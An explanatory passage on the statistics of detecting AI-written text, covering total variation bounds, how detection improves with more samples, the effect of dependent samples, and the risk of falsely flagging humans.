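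This is weak evidence about current assistants. Reducing the vocabulary to five labels hides most of the differences between texts, so the measured distance can fall even if the full distance doesn't. GPT-2 also had no assistant training, and in Pagan and colleagues' experiment assistant training made text easier to detect. Watermarks are designed to increase TV, so the theorem allows good detection of watermarked text as long as the mark survives.

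Real detectors' results put a lower bound on TV, which must be at least the gap between the share of AI texts a detector flags and the share of human texts it flags. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram caught 90% of the AI passages that imitated an author and flagged no human ones. Apart from sampling error, TV was therefore at least 0.9 for those passages of about 500 words. GPTZero correctly classified about 77% of Hager and colleagues' single dialogues, half of which had AI witnesses. Its two rates therefore differed by about 55 points, so TV was at least about 0.55.

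### How more text helps

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that even a small difference becomes detectable with enough text. They prove this for a set of samples, such as sentences or posts, that all come from the same source. If the TV between human and AI samples is δ, and δ is greater than 0, the best possible detector reaches an AUROC of ε with a number of samples of the order

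n = Ω((1/δ²) × log(1/(1 − ε)))

The symbol Ω means that n grows at least in proportion to the expression in brackets, but it doesn't give an exact number. The target ε can be at least 0.5 and less than 1. Halving δ quadruples the expression, and if δ is 0, no amount of text helps.

The reply is consistent with Sadasivan and colleagues' theorem, which applies to a collection of texts as well as to a single text. The total variation distance between human and AI text is larger for a collection, so the upper limit on a detector's AUROC is higher.

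For example, suppose 55% of an AI's messages have some feature, such as a final full stop, compared with 45% of human messages. The total variation distance (TV) is then only 0.1 per message. The table shows how well a detector could do by counting the feature, if the messages are independent.

| Messages | AUROC | Detection rate with 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.61 | 2% |
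| 100 | 0.92 | 38% |
| 400 | 0.998 | 95% |

The feature would be almost useless in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, where a witness wrote about four messages, but it would be strong evidence over 400 posts from a social media account, the kind of case Chakraborty and colleagues have in mind. The seller might therefore learn more from a buyer's old posts than from the chat, provided the same person or program wrote both.

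The theorem requires the samples to be independent and to come from the same probability distribution. Messages in a chat are not independent, because each one responds to what came before. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore prove a second version for text that falls into separate groups, such as topics, with related samples inside each group. If A is the expression in brackets above, the requirement becomes

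n = Ω(A + B + √(AB)), where B = (1/δ) × Σ(cⱼ − 1)ρⱼ

Here cⱼ is the number of samples in group j, ρⱼ is how strongly those samples depend on one another, and Σ sums over the groups. When ρⱼ is 0 for every group, B disappears, leaving the original condition. If the account had written only 40 different posts and posted each one ten times to make up the 400, this dependence would lower the detection rate in the example from 95% to about 14%.

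In Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, detection also improved with more text. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 with one sample to 0.97 with two. Under the bell-curve model, a second independent sample would raise it only to about 0.81, so something else probably changed as well, such as the number of training examples after the researchers combined texts into pairs. In another test, paraphrasing lowered detection by about 15%, though detection still improved with longer texts.

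The best possible detector in both theorems also uses the exact probabilities that a human and an AI would write each text. Real detectors have to estimate these probabilities from examples, and collecting more posts from an account doesn't correct errors in those estimates.

The posts on a personal account also all come from one person rather than a random selection of people. Someone who ends 55% of their messages with a full stop, like the AI in the example, would have a 95% chance of being falsely accused after 400 posts. More text from such a person makes the detector more confident in the wrong answer. Posts from before chatbots became common could reveal the mistake by showing that the person already wrote that way.
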